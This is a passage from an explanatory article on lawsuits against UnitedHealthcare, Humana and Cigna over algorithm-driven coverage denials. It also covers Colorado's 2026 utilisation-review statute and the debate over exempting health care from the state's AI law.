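The best-known case began in Minnesota in November 2023. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, describes how UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation for Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had fractured his leg and ankle, and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, an algorithm from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how long the patient will need care. Potter reports that naviHealth's internal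 documents show a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction.

UnitedHealthcare denies that AI makes its coverage decisions. It said its staff use the tool to suggest care and help patients plan their next step, according to a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

The 90% error rate that news reports often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. If these figures are right, for every 10,000 patients refused, 20 appealed and 18 won. Those 20 probably had unusually strong cases, so their success rate is weak evidence of how many of the other 9,980 should have won, though it suggests that some of them gave up on care they were owed.

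The patients' main theory is breach of contract. According to Chipman and Graham's *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (2026), UnitedHealth's plan documents said clinicians would make coverage decisions, and the patients say using nH Predict was inconsistent with this. That theory helped them get evidence, because the court let them investigate whether the company had kept its promise. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes the 9 March 2026 order as requiring an expansive set of documents.

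The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The court expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. In August 2026 UnitedHealth tried to add a defence that courts can't award damages that would in effect change a rate filed with regulators. The patients argued in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the request came more than a year too late.

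Humana also used nH Predict, and members of its plans have sued it in Kentucky. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the members can pursue claims of fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and bad faith, based on Humana's failure to tell them it was using the software. Unlike UnitedHealth, Humana bought the tool from another company, naviHealth. If Humana loses, its chance of recovering money from naviHealth will depend largely on the contract between them.

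The third case, in California, concerns Cigna's PxDx algorithm. The patients say in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna's doctors used the algorithm to deny thousands of claims at once "without meaningful medical review". Potter puts the alleged speed at about one claim a second. Georgetown Law's *Kisting-Leung et al. v. Cigna Corporation et al* lists the legal theories as bad faith, unjust enrichment, interference with contracts and violation of California's unfair competition law.

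The case against Cigna was still open on 24 August 2026, when the parties asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Georgetown's list of court filings includes an "order of dismissal" of 13 August, which could be mistaken for a Cigna win, but the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed the day before dismissed only one patient and left two others in the case.

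Patients in these cases may struggle to prove that an algorithm played any part in denying them coverage. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, some insurers have denied that the software handled the claims in question. A notice like the one Colorado requires from landlords would settle whether an algorithm was used.

Colorado's fault section would not have divided the damages in any of these cases, even if the refusals had happened in Denver in 2027, because it covers discrimination suits and these patients are suing over broken promises and unfair practices. If the baker sued on the same grounds, her plan would have to rely on its contract with the algorithm's vendor, or on other law, to make the vendor share the damages.

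### Colorado's new law on coverage decisions

The baker gets more help from a separate statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), which Polis signed on 2 June 2026. It governs *utilisation review*, a health plan's process for deciding whether treatment is medically necessary. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists it as one of seven state laws passed that year on insurers' use of AI.

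From 1 January 2027, an insurer may not deny coverage as medically unnecessary based solely on an AI system's output. A licensed clinician competent to judge the specific medical issues must review and approve the denial. The system must also consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances rather than rely only on group data. An algorithm that predicted a 16-day stay for the baker just because similar patients had stayed that long would break that rule.

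The insurer must tell state regulators where it uses AI in the process and how people oversee it. It must also keep audit logs and review the system's results periodically. Some outside companies, such as pharmacy benefit managers and firms that conduct reviews for insurers, have to meet these requirements too, but a vendor that only supplies the software does not.

The enacted sentence mentions only denials of coverage, although several summaries, including those of Snell & Wilmer and the Hospital Association, state that a clinician must also review delays. The sentence doesn't define "review". If a doctor approved the denial of the baker's coverage after a one-second look, the plan would say that a clinician had reviewed it. Regulators could reasonably answer that nobody can evaluate a hip fracture in a second, but the law sets no minimum time and lists no documents that the clinician must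 read. The 2026 Act's stricter standard for "meaningful human review" doesn't apply to these decisions.

The law also has a drafting error that may widen its reach. It defines an AI system by referring to section 6-1-1701(2), which contained that definition in the 2024 Act. From 1 January 2027, the same subsection will define automated decision-making technology instead. Marmor and colleagues point out that this term covers simpler systems, including one that checks whether an answer falls within a set range. An insurer with an old rule-based program might therefore have to follow the new law, though it could argue that the legislature meant to regulate only artificial intelligence.

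The statute gives patients no right to sue, and it can't cover everyone. Lokken and the Humana members had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's insurance for older people, and federal law displaces most state regulation of those plans. Another federal law keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. The baker benefits from the statute because she bought her own plan.

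### The case for the exemption and against it

Hospitals argue that the law already regulates them heavily. The Colorado Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence* says health care, unlike other industries, already has strict laws on patient privacy, discrimination and standards of care. The association's recap of the session adds that the 2024 Act "was not built with health care in mind", and that hospital leaders in the governor's group secured the exemption to protect clinical decisions and avoid duplication. Hospitals could also cite a 2024 federal rule that required those receiving federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by the tools they use in patient care.

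This argument is persuasive for advice that a doctor discusses with a patient. If a tool recommends a drug, the doctor can disagree, and the patient can ask why. The argument is much less persuasive for the welder, because no doctor discussed the ranking with him and none of the laws the hospitals cite would normally have led anyone to tell him about it.

ATA Action wanted to exempt every health-care provider, whether or not HIPAA covers it. It complained that the Act treats cash-only clinics differently even though HIPAA has no specific provisions on automated decisions. It also warned that the exception for "routine scheduling" is unclear in medicine, where the date of an appointment can determine whether a patient gets care in time. Its point about HIPAA is correct, but it is an equally good argument against exempting hospitals, because a privacy law that doesn't deal with automated decisions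 is a poor reason to excuse anyone from explaining them.

Patient advocates mostly accepted the exemption as part of a larger bargain. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, who sat on the working group, told legislators that all sides had made concessions, according to Westword. Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026) reported that the ACLU's public policy director, Anaya Robinson, also supported the bill, while other consumer advocates wanted more protections for the public.

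Potter's figures on Medicare Advantage are the best argument against the exemption. In 2023 these plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment. Patients appealed only about 12% of the refusals, but won more than 80% of those appeals. People made many of these decisions without an algorithm, and a notice about software wouldn't lead every patient to appeal. But a decision is harder to challenge when patients don't know how the plan or hospital reached it.

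The legislature could have exempted treatment advice and still required an explanation when a tool decides who gets a service. Hospitals would have objected to the cost, with some reason. The Durango hospital would have had to write to 3,800 people about a nurse most of them had never requested. The hospital could have reduced that burden by describing the ranking on its website and explaining individual results only to patients who asked.
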